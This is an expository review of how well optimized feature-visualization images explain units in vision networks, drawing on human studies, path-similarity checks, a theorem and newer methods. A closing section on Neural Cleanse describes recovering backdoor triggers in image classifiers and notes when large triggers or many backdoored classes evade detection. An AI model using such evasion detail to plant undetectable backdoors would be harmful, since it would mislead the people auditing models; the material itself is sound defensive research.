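The photographs that most activate three units in InceptionV1 suggest that the units detect baseballs, animal faces and clouds. The units' optimized images instead suggest stripes, snouts and a fluffy texture. Olah and colleagues use such pairs to argue that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what only correlates with its activation. If stripes alone are enough to activate the first unit, its optimized image doesn't need to include a ball.

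This is a good argument about what can drive the unit. It takes two more premises to reach a conclusion about photographs:

- The maximum is representative. Ordinary inputs activate the unit because they contain a weaker or messier version of what the optimized image shows.
- People can read the image correctly. Someone who looks at it will name the property that matters and not some incidental detail.

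Olah and colleagues point out that optimization usually produces one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows what activates the unit strongly, moderately and barely at all. They also describe a unit whose optimized image shows two eyes and some downward curves, which a viewer could easily misread as a sign that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

To find out, they optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

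Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all positions in a layer and aᵢ(x, y) is channel i's activation at one position. The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The search then maximizes the unit's activation minus a penalty for pairs of images with similar tables. Some of the resulting images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur.

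Even the method's advocates treat the optimized image as a source of hypotheses and check them against photographs. The check matters because the reward for variety can itself add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

If people can read optimized images correctly, the images should help them predict how a unit responds to a photograph they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues first tested this for units in the middle of a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were optimized in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

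In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs.

Optimized images clearly contain usable information, but less than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline. People familiar with these networks did no better than others, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain the gap. Hand-picking units that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference either, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain it.

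Photographs may have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that we explain a unit mainly to understand its behavior on natural inputs, which seems right if the question is about real data. But participants can do well on the task without knowing what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to birds, and its strongest photographs all show birds on branches, the correct test photograph probably shows a bird on a branch too, so a participant who thinks the unit detects branches will still choose it. The supposed advantage of optimized images is that they leave out such correlates.

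### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

Comments from reviewers and audiences prompted a second study that tested causal understanding more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They positioned the square to leave the unit's activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who thinks the bird unit detects branches should now get the answer wrong.

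The project involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each version of the main experiment. Two of the researchers also did every version themselves, as experts. The crowd workers' results were:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The margins of error were three to five percentage points, and only the version without references differed significantly from the others. Two simple rules that ignore the unit were each right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One rule was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of pixels. Inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two experts did only slightly better.

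If isolating the cause helps people, optimized images should have helped more on this test, but they did only equally well. A small advantage could still lie within the margins of error. The square is also fairly coarse, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover what matters. If the square hides a dog's entire face, knowing that the unit responds to the snout in particular doesn't help.

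Like the optimized images, the partly blurred photographs didn't help people more than ordinary photographs did, even though they showed the cause directly by keeping only the patch that mattered most to the unit in focus. This is a reason not to blame the optimized images alone. Perhaps people find it hard to apply what they learn about a unit to a partly covered picture, however they learned it. The result for optimized images counts against the claim that they give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to show the cause.

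### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had more than 1,900 crowd workers repeat the original task of choosing between two photographs, this time for 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 89 million parameters, compared with 6.8 million for InceptionV1, and some were trained on 400 million images.

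With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, again compared with 50% for guessing. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks tested with them. The researchers didn't make optimized images for the other two networks, both vision transformers (a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches), because there was no generally accepted method for doing so.

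One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input. In theory, such a network should have fewer of the noise patterns that spoil optimized images. Participants did substantially better with its optimized images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful.

These scores come from the easiest test photographs, those near the very top and bottom of the unit's activations on ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. In a collection of over a million images, more than 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than a photograph at that level. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimized images, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. People therefore learned something about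 the unit's peak from either kind of reference, but much less about its responses just below that peak.

The harder test would be unfair if the unit responded to something different at these lower activation levels. The researchers argue that it doesn't, because activations taper off smoothly from a single peak instead of forming a separate cluster at the top. That makes two sharply distinct kinds of response less likely, but two overlapping kinds could also produce a smooth curve.

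### Curve detectors from strong to weak activations

Participants in these experiments could answer wrongly because they misread the image, or because the image that most strongly activates a unit isn't representative of what the unit responds to. Telling these apart requires studying inputs that activate the unit less strongly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this for units in InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves at particular orientations. These units are unusually easy to study because curves are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the input.

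Optimized images for these units always show curves, even when the optimization rewards variety. The photographs are more ambiguous, since many of those that most activate one unit, number 379 in its layer, show clocks. To find out why, Cammarata and colleagues split the unit's value before the ReLU, Σ wᵢaᵢ + b, into the contributions wᵢaᵢ of each unit in the previous layer, where aᵢ is that unit's activation and wᵢ is its weight. The contributions came from the curves in the photographs, so in this case the optimized image identified a cause that might not have been clear from the photographs alone.

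The unit's response also weakens as curves differ more from the one in its optimized image, which is what we would expect if the unit detects that curve. Photographs that activate it strongly contain similar curves, while those that activate it weakly tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly misaligned. Straight lines leave it near the threshold, and curves facing well away from its preferred orientation inhibit it most.

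Drawn curves allowed a more systematic test because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The drawings that activated the unit most were similar in orientation and curvature to the optimized image, and they raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Angles activated it less, but its activation increased as the researchers rounded them off step by step.

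The weights provide another check. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. The handmade units approximated the real ones on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, so the curves in the optimized images are unlikely to be a quirk of the optimization method. But the comparison doesn't show how closely the two sets of units would match on photographs.

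### What remains unexplained at weak activations

Unit 379 is inactive for about 89% of the image patches in the dataset, and when it does fire, it usually fires weakly. To see what causes these weak activations, Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated the unit. Images that activated it strongly almost always contained curves, but many that activated it weakly seemed to contain no relevant curve.

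How much this matters depends on whether one counts activations or weights them by size. Weak activations far outnumber strong ones, but Cammarata and colleagues prefer to weight each activation level a by its probability, a · p(a), which gives its contribution to the unit's average output. If a unit reaches 10 on 1% of patches and 1 on another 10%, the two groups contribute equally. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output.

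Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They have some evidence for labeling errors, since pictures of the previous layer's contributions revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. He could not confirm these curves by eye because he had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. But the researchers also made these pictures by optimization, for a weighted combination of units in the previous layer, so the evidence relies on the method it is supposed to support. The unit might have some secondary function at weak activations, though they argue that it would have to be rare.

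Labeling errors also make it hard to say how many curves the unit misses. Most of the images labeled as curves came from the range where it fired weakly or not at all, but many of those labels could be mistakes. In a hypothetical case where clear curves occur in one patch in 10,000 and the labeler wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the others, false curves would outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. Cammarata and colleagues declined to report a figure for missed curves because of this problem.

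Even where "curve detector" is the right description of a unit, it predicts the activation only roughly. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. The comparisons also cover only what makes the unit fire, not how its output affects the network's classifications.

Curve detectors are much easier to summarize with one optimized image than a unit that responds to both animal faces and cars would be. Even so, the individual units don't fully account for curve detection. Cammarata and colleagues found gaps in the orientations that the units in one layer cover. Gorton (2024) fitted sparse dictionaries to InceptionV1's early layers and found additional curve detectors, as well as evidence that some units with no clear individual meaning help to represent interpretable features. An optimized image of such a unit could accurately show what activates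 it and still reveal little about its role.

### When top photographs and optimized images disagree

Optimized images and the strongest photographs lead to the same conclusion about the curve detectors, but the two can disagree. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) deliberately altered AlexNet, an early image classifier, with almost no loss of accuracy. The photographs that most activated its units changed drastically, while the optimized images stayed largely the same. One unit's optimized image still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs now showed goldfish.

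After the change, the top photographs may have been a more misleading guide to a unit's behavior on real data than the optimized image was. In the version with goldfish, the units' rankings of a large set of photographs before and after the change had an average correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much of a unit's ordinary behavior could therefore survive even though a few goldfish photographs moved into the top places. Nanfack and colleagues also warn against concluding that optimized images are harder to manipulate, since they had not tried to manipulate them. Geirhos and colleagues used silent units to show that optimized images can be manipulated without affecting the network's response to photographs.

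Both results come from altered networks, so neither shows how often the two kinds of image disagree in ordinary networks. But they show that agreement at the highest activations is no substitute for examining the rest of the activation range. Photographs sampled at random from several activation levels, as in the curve study, are a better check on either kind of image.

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and the 2017 method of optimizing images. More recent methods, including *VITAL* (2025) and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aim to produce more natural images, so the human scores above may not apply to them.

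## Whether optimized images and photographs pass through the same units

Two images can activate a unit equally strongly through different units in earlier layers. Suppose a unit near the end of a network computes a + b, where a responds to fur and b to a checkerboard pattern. A photograph with a = 4 and b = 0 and an optimized image with a = 0 and b = 4 produce the same activation. A researcher who traced the optimized image back through the network would describe a mechanism that the photograph did not use. Experiments that measure only the final unit can't detect this difference. The curve detector study also examined the previous layer, but those units are only a few layers from the input, so there were few layers in which the routes could differ.

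### The path-similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for deeper units. They reason that if an optimized image explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as those photographs do. They ran the check on the last layer of InceptionV1, which has one unit for each ImageNet class, so there is no doubt about which photographs each unit should respond to. It works as follows:

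1. Choose a class. Produce optimized images for its unit with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and collect photographs of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for an optimized image and those for a photograph. This measures how well the two images agree on which values in the layer are large and which are small. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
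4. Compute the same correlation for pairs of photographs from the same class and for pairs from different classes.
5. Average each kind of correlation and rescale the result.

If s_opt is the average for optimized images paired with photographs of their class, and s_same and s_diff are the averages for the two kinds of photograph pairs, the score for a layer is

(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

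A score of 1 means optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the optimized images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of a different class do. For example, if s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.20 and s_opt is 0.22, the score is 0.2. The correlation uses only ranks, so an optimized image that makes every activation ten times as large doesn't score lower for that reason.

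Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in every layer would take about 1,800 years, so they used ten randomly chosen classes, ten optimized images for each, and a fraction of the possible pairs. The similarity score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. A score near 0 means that the activations from an optimized image for "cat" would resemble those from a photograph of a pizza about as much as those from a photograph of a cat. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

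The scores are bound to rise somewhat near the output, because the search increases the class unit's activation and so has to engage whatever feeds directly into it. The low scores in earlier layers are more informative.

### What a low score means

An optimized image of a cat doesn't need a sofa, a lawn or natural lighting, so we should expect it to differ from photographs in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but reply that the score is also low in middle layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. If the image is to explain how the network recognizes cats, those layers should respond to it as they do to paws and ears in photographs.

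The reply is persuasive only if photographs of one class share a pathway. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) provides some support for this. It traced the main pathways of images from CIFAR, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, through 18 layers, and found that images shared pathways only with others of the same category. But one shared part, in the third layer, corresponded to the background. Some of the similarity between photographs of a class may therefore come from background scenery that an optimized image should leave out.

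The check can conflict with the main argument for optimization, which is that it separates causes from correlates. Suppose a unit responds to grass because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. An image of grass alone identifies the cause correctly, but would probably score lower than a realistic image of a cow on grass. Geirhos and colleagues use a similar example to show that a misleading image can pass their check, but it also shows that a good image can lose points. This could explain a middling score, but a score near 0 is hard to explain this way, because grass alone should resemble a cow on grass more than a pizza does.

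The correlation also depends on where things appear in the image. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, and the check compares them one by one. Photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, whereas optimized images often scatter fragments across the frame, so the same channels could be active for both but in different places. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

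The rescaling adds some noise. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer where the two differ by 0.02, a change of only 0.01 in s_opt still moves the score by half the scale. The pattern across dozens of layers is therefore more trustworthy than any single layer's score.

A reviewer asked whether optimized images fail only because they are unlike the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the photograph correlations on two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard models lose 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in both collections were still far more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. They conclude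 that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result.

This doesn't fully answer the reviewer, because both photographs in each pair came from the same collection. It shows that unfamiliar photographs resemble one another inside the network, but not that they resemble familiar ones. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be a more direct test. But even if the network processes optimized images differently because they are unusual, they are still a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

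Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for an optimized image to be trustworthy. They compare the check to an X-ray, which can detect a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. For instance, photographs that strongly activate a unit pass by default, even if they all contain a bird on a branch and so don't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

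Their conclusion that optimized images don't explain how networks process natural images is broader than the evidence. They tested only final-layer units in one network, with one method of optimization, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. For those units, though, the check is a good reason not to assume that a circuit traced from optimized images also processes photographs. The silent units also showed that someone who controls a network can make its optimized images unrelated to its behavior on photographs.

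### Why the maximum doesn't determine the rest

As the unit ReLU(a + 3b) showed, knowing where a unit peaks doesn't determine how it behaves elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the peak guarantees nothing about other inputs unless the analyst already knows a lot about the unit.

We can treat the unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect search gives the analyst an image with the highest activation, an image with the lowest, and both activations. The analyst may then use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

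A rule that always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, another function of the same kind has the same four values as the unit but differs from the rule's prediction by at least half the range on some input.

The functions f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = x^(1/10), for a single input x between 0 and 1, show why. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but they differ everywhere in between. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.93. An analyst who knows only the minimum and maximum has to make the same prediction for both, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them. As the powers become more extreme, this error approaches 0.5, which is the largest error the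 analyst could make by always guessing the midpoint. The published proof uses functions made of straight segments, which a large enough neural network can reproduce exactly.

Geirhos and colleagues also consider an easier task, which is to say only whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Their results for both tasks are:

| What the analyst knows about the function | Can they predict its value, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
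|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
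| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee, so a prediction may still happen to be right.

The list of failures includes weighted sums, the simplest functions a network computes, because the search pushes every input to its limit. The result depends on the sign of each weight but not its size. For example, if x₁ and x₂ must stay between 0 and 1, then 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). But at (1, 0), the first sum is 0.9 and the second is 0.1.

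When the limit is on the length of the input instead of on each separate value, the peak of ReLU(a + 3b) lies in the direction of its weights. An analyst who already knows that the unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum can then recover both weights from the peak and the activation there. The recovery depends mostly on that prior knowledge, which is realistic for a unit in the first layer but not for one that sits behind dozens of other units.

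The row about the rate of change is the most useful in practice. If an activation can change only slowly, images close to the peak must also have high activations. Training a network to withstand adversarial changes tends to reduce this rate, which fits the earlier finding that people did better with optimized images from such a network.

This worst-case result shows that misleading functions exist, not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple, so ordinary training could plausibly learn similar functions, but how often it does is an open question. The theorem also concerns the error on the worst possible image, which could be a noise pattern that nobody would photograph. Considering only photographs would not restore the guarantee, because two functions with the same extremes can differ on photographs as easily as on noise.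 The typical error could still be much smaller than the worst-case error.

The human experiments are compatible with the theorem for the same reason. People did better than guessing when they used optimized images to predict which photographs activate a unit, so their way of reading the images must work for many of the units tested. But they can't tell from an image whether it will work for the next unit. The theorem also extends to a unit's top photographs, because one can infer little about the rest of a function from its few highest points.

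The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units that had human interpretability scores. They started with each unit's 20 most activating photographs, optimized them further, and measured how sharply the search changed direction from step to step. Units whose search began in a straighter line had better scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between the size of the turns and the score. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02. They describe the evidence as preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the choice of measure.

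### Making optimized images more natural

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method for optimizing images. Several methods are designed to keep the images closer to natural ones, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on real pictures.

The lightest constraint comes from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. When Fel and colleagues optimized images for a vision transformer with the older method, the results had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Their method, MACO, therefore fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

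x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r contains the average magnitudes over a set of photographs, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The method fixes the magnitudes because research on human vision found that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

MACO needs real data only to compute r, the average Fourier magnitudes of a set of photographs. A researcher can compute r once and reuse it for any network, and the photographs don't have to be the network's own training set. Because r is an average over many pictures, it contains almost no information about particular objects, so it is unlikely to put a branch next to every bird. But it does little to make the network process the optimized image as it would a photograph, because many very different pictures, including noise, have the same magnitudes.

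The main evaluation of MACO doesn't include the path check. Its closest equivalent is the distance between an optimized image and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. On three networks, MACO reduced this distance by 19% to 40% compared with the older method. These figures can't be placed on the scale from 0 to 1 without the distances between photographs of the same class and of different classes. Other classifiers also recognized MACO's images more often. For images made from one network, a ResNet, six other classifiers chose the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. In a study with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class unit more, while the older method's images had no significant effect.

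Fel and colleagues note that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious feature might require an image that departs from the frequencies of natural images. They also found that removing the random crops and noise that MACO applies during the search more than doubled the class unit's score but made the images look less like photographs. A researcher who wants natural-looking inputs therefore has to accept ones that don't activate the unit most strongly.

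Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, respond to the claim that optimized images take unnatural paths through a network. They say their method produces images with natural activation paths, based on a quantitative comparison with activations from photographs. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes the method as optimizing pixels directly, with a light penalty on high frequencies, random shifts and distortions, and a term that rewards variety. None of these techniques is new, so any improvement must come from how the method combines and tunes them.

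Tagade and Rumbelow call the approach "data-independent", which is accurate for producing the images, since no step uses a photograph. But checking that the images take natural paths through the network requires photographs. A researcher without any would have to assume that a result from public image classifiers holds for the network they are studying, which may have a different architecture and very different training data.

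An optimized image could also follow an entirely natural path through the network and still leave out the mechanism the analyst is looking for. In the competition, entrants looked for backdoors in an image classifier. According to its description, Prototype Generation may struggle to find them at scale, because a network can learn many ordinary features for the same class and the search may return those instead.

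*VITAL*, the 2025 method that matches the distribution of real activations, uses much more from real images. For a class unit, it uses randomly selected photographs from the class. For a unit inside the network, it uses the patches of training images that activate the unit most. It then adjusts the synthesized image until each channel's activations, sorted by size, match those of the real images, regardless of position. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 1 and 5 at three positions in a real image, and 2, 9 and 3 in the synthesized one. Sorting pairs 2 with 0, 3 with 1, and 9 with 5, so the loss is (2² + 2² + 4²)/3 = 8.

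Copying activations from real photographs brings back the problem of correlated features. If every photograph of a bird's beak also contains grass, matching their activations will tend to add grass to the optimized image. To prevent this, *VITAL* can weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. If the estimate is right, grass that doesn't affect the unit should then disappear.

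The resulting images are much easier to recognize. For a ResNet-50, CLIP, a separately trained model, identified the class of 67% of *VITAL*'s images, against 69% for real photographs, 30% for DeepInversion and 13% for MACO. This is good evidence that the images look like the class, but not that the network processes them as it processes photographs. The main evaluation doesn't include the path check either. It shows that images of five dog breeds lie among photographs of the right breed in the second-to-last layer, but even the older method's images scored better on the path check near the end of the network than in earlier layers.

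If someone did run the check on *VITAL*, a high score would be partly due to the method itself, which matches the activations of reference photographs in a few chosen layers. A fair test would use other layers and photographs that weren't references. A researcher with suitable photographs of every class could study the network directly on those instead of on optimized images.

*ProDG* (2026) targets settings such as healthcare, where researchers may have no access to the training data. It generates typical examples of a class from a frozen network, without using any of that network's data, by optimizing prompts for FLUX, a third-party image generator trained on real pictures. As with other learned priors, some of what the images show may come from FLUX rather than the network. In a hospital, FLUX may also have learned little about the kind of scan the network was built for.

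### Images with the same activations and a different appearance

Methods that make optimized images look natural assume that a network processes natural-looking images the way it processes photographs. Model metamers test this assumption directly. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same color. A model metamer is an image optimized to produce the same activations as a given photograph in one layer of a network.

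Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers from more than a dozen vision networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the results. People could still recognize some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. People also could not recognize spoken words in metamers from the deep layers of two audio networks. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable than any other change to the networks did, but people still recognized them less often than the networks did.

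If a metamer matches a photograph exactly in some layer, and no connections bypass that layer, every later layer receives the same input and produces the same output. The metamer would then get a perfect score on the path check from that layer on, even though a person sees only noise. Because the earlier layers may still have processed the two images quite differently, as in the example of fur and checkerboards, Geirhos and colleagues don't treat the rise in similarity in the last third of InceptionV1 as proof of a shared path.

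It also follows that an unrecognizable image can be a good input for studying the later layers. Its activations there are the same as the original photograph's, so whatever a researcher finds would hold for the photograph too. This doesn't help anyone who lacks real data, since making a metamer requires the photograph, but it shows that an image doesn't have to look natural to people to be processed like a natural one.

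It is less clear why the metamers look like noise. One explanation is that each network is insensitive to differences that people notice, and that much of this insensitivity is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports evidence for this: a metamer from a late layer of a single network remained unrecognizable, but optimizing one image to match the photograph in several networks at once could produce a natural-looking image. Earlier work also found that people tend to recognize a network's metamers when other networks do. Requiring agreement between networks might therefore filter out one network's quirks, although that would be a drawback for a researcher studying them.

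The search method also affects which kind of image a researcher finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers found by following gradients with images from its own gradient-free search for changes that a network ignores. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized the gradient-free images far more often than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images were further from the original photograph. So a network can treat both a noisy image and a recognizable one as equivalent to the same photograph.

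## Recovered and implanted triggers in image classifiers

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary unit responds to, so people can dispute whether an optimized image shows it accurately. With a backdoor, the answer is closer to known because researchers plant the trigger themselves. They then search the trained network as an analyst who didn't know the trigger would, and compare what they recover with what they planted.

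In this section, "real data" means photographs that carry the implanted trigger, because a well-made backdoor does nothing on ordinary photographs. The network usually saw such images in training, and an attacker would use them later. A mechanism found with a recovered trigger holds on real data if the implanted trigger works through the same mechanism.

### Searching every class for a shortcut

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a classifier mistake many different traffic signs for a stop sign normally requires changing a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for "stop sign", changing a few pixels is enough. For each class, the method therefore looks for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign any image to that class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change.

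The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Applying them to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

so a pixel keeps its color where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's color where the mask is 1. For each class y, the search minimizes

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a collection of clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the network f assigns the altered image to y. The term |m| adds up the mask's values, so it is roughly the number of replaced pixels, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the images. One mask and one pattern have to work on all of them, unlike an adversarial example, which only has to work on the image it was made for.

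The search needs real images to put the pattern on, but they don't have to come from the training set; half of the test images worked about as well. An image with a recovered trigger is natural except for the optimized patch, so it departs less from real data than an image optimized from noise.

To decide which masks are abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use a rule based on medians, which a few extreme values barely affect:

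1. Find the median mask size across all classes.
2. Find each class's distance from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. Divide each distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get the class's anomaly index. If the sizes follow a bell curve, 1.4826 × MAD equals their standard deviation.
4. Flag every class that has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

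Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with mask sizes of 90, 60, 10, 150, 80, 100 and 75. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 10, 20, 70, 70, 0, 20 and 5. The median distance is 20, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 20 ≈ 29.7. The class with a mask of 10 has an index of 70/29.7 ≈ 2.4, and the rule flags it. The class with a mask of 150 has the same index, but the rule does not flag it because a large mask is not a sign of a shortcut. If the third mask had been 30 instead of 10, its index would have been 1.7, and the rule would have missed the backdoor.

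This kind of escape also happened in practice when Wang and colleagues planted white squares of increasing size as triggers in a network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel pictures of traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, the recovered mask no longer stood out from those of the other classes. The rule also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because small masks were then no longer unusual. In that case, the search still recovered triggers that looked like the implanted ones.

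In the main experiments, all six backdoored networks had a class with an index above 3, and no class in their clean versions reached 2. In one backdoored network, which recognizes the faces of 1,283 people, the rule also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets. Wang and colleagues consider those classes unusually vulnerable. But if mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of the 1,283 would fall below the cutoff by chance, so the false alarms may not be evidence of unusual vulnerability. The bell curve is at best a rough guide, though, because the clean version of the network had no false alarms.

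### How closely the recovered triggers matched

Wang and colleagues attacked four of the six networks with BadNets, which puts a pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to the attacker's class. The pattern was a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the developers of the Trojan Attack, which doesn't need the original training data. The attacker designs the trigger to strongly excite chosen neurons, so the implanted trigger is itself an optimized input.

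The table compares the triggers. Size is the sum of the mask's values. The last column shows the overlap between the groups of neurons each trigger affects most, with each group containing the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer. Overlap is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either.

| Network | Implanted size | Recovered size | Same position? | Neuron overlap |
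|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | Yes | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 23 | Yes | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | Yes | 0.78 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 | No | 0.10 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 | No | 0.12 |

Every recovered trigger had an attack success rate above 97.5%, slightly higher than the implanted triggers. This was nearly guaranteed because the search optimized for attack success. The other comparisons are more informative because the search didn't optimize for what they measure.

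For the BadNets networks, the search found the right corner each time. Three of the four recovered triggers were close to the right size, but the one for PubFig was less than a third of the right size. The colors were less accurate, and the triggers recovered from networks that take color images had many non-white pixels. For the two Trojan networks, the recovered triggers were in the wrong place, looked different, and were between an eleventh and a sixth of the size of the implanted ones.

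Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The penalty on size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and color. Because of the second reason, the implanted trigger may not be a reliable known answer, since the experimenter knows which pattern was in the training images but not what the network learned from it. If 12 of the 16 white pixels are enough to set off the backdoor, the recovered trigger could be a more accurate description of the network than the implanted one. A researcher could check this by deleting the other four pixels from the implanted trigger and measuring whether its success rate falls.

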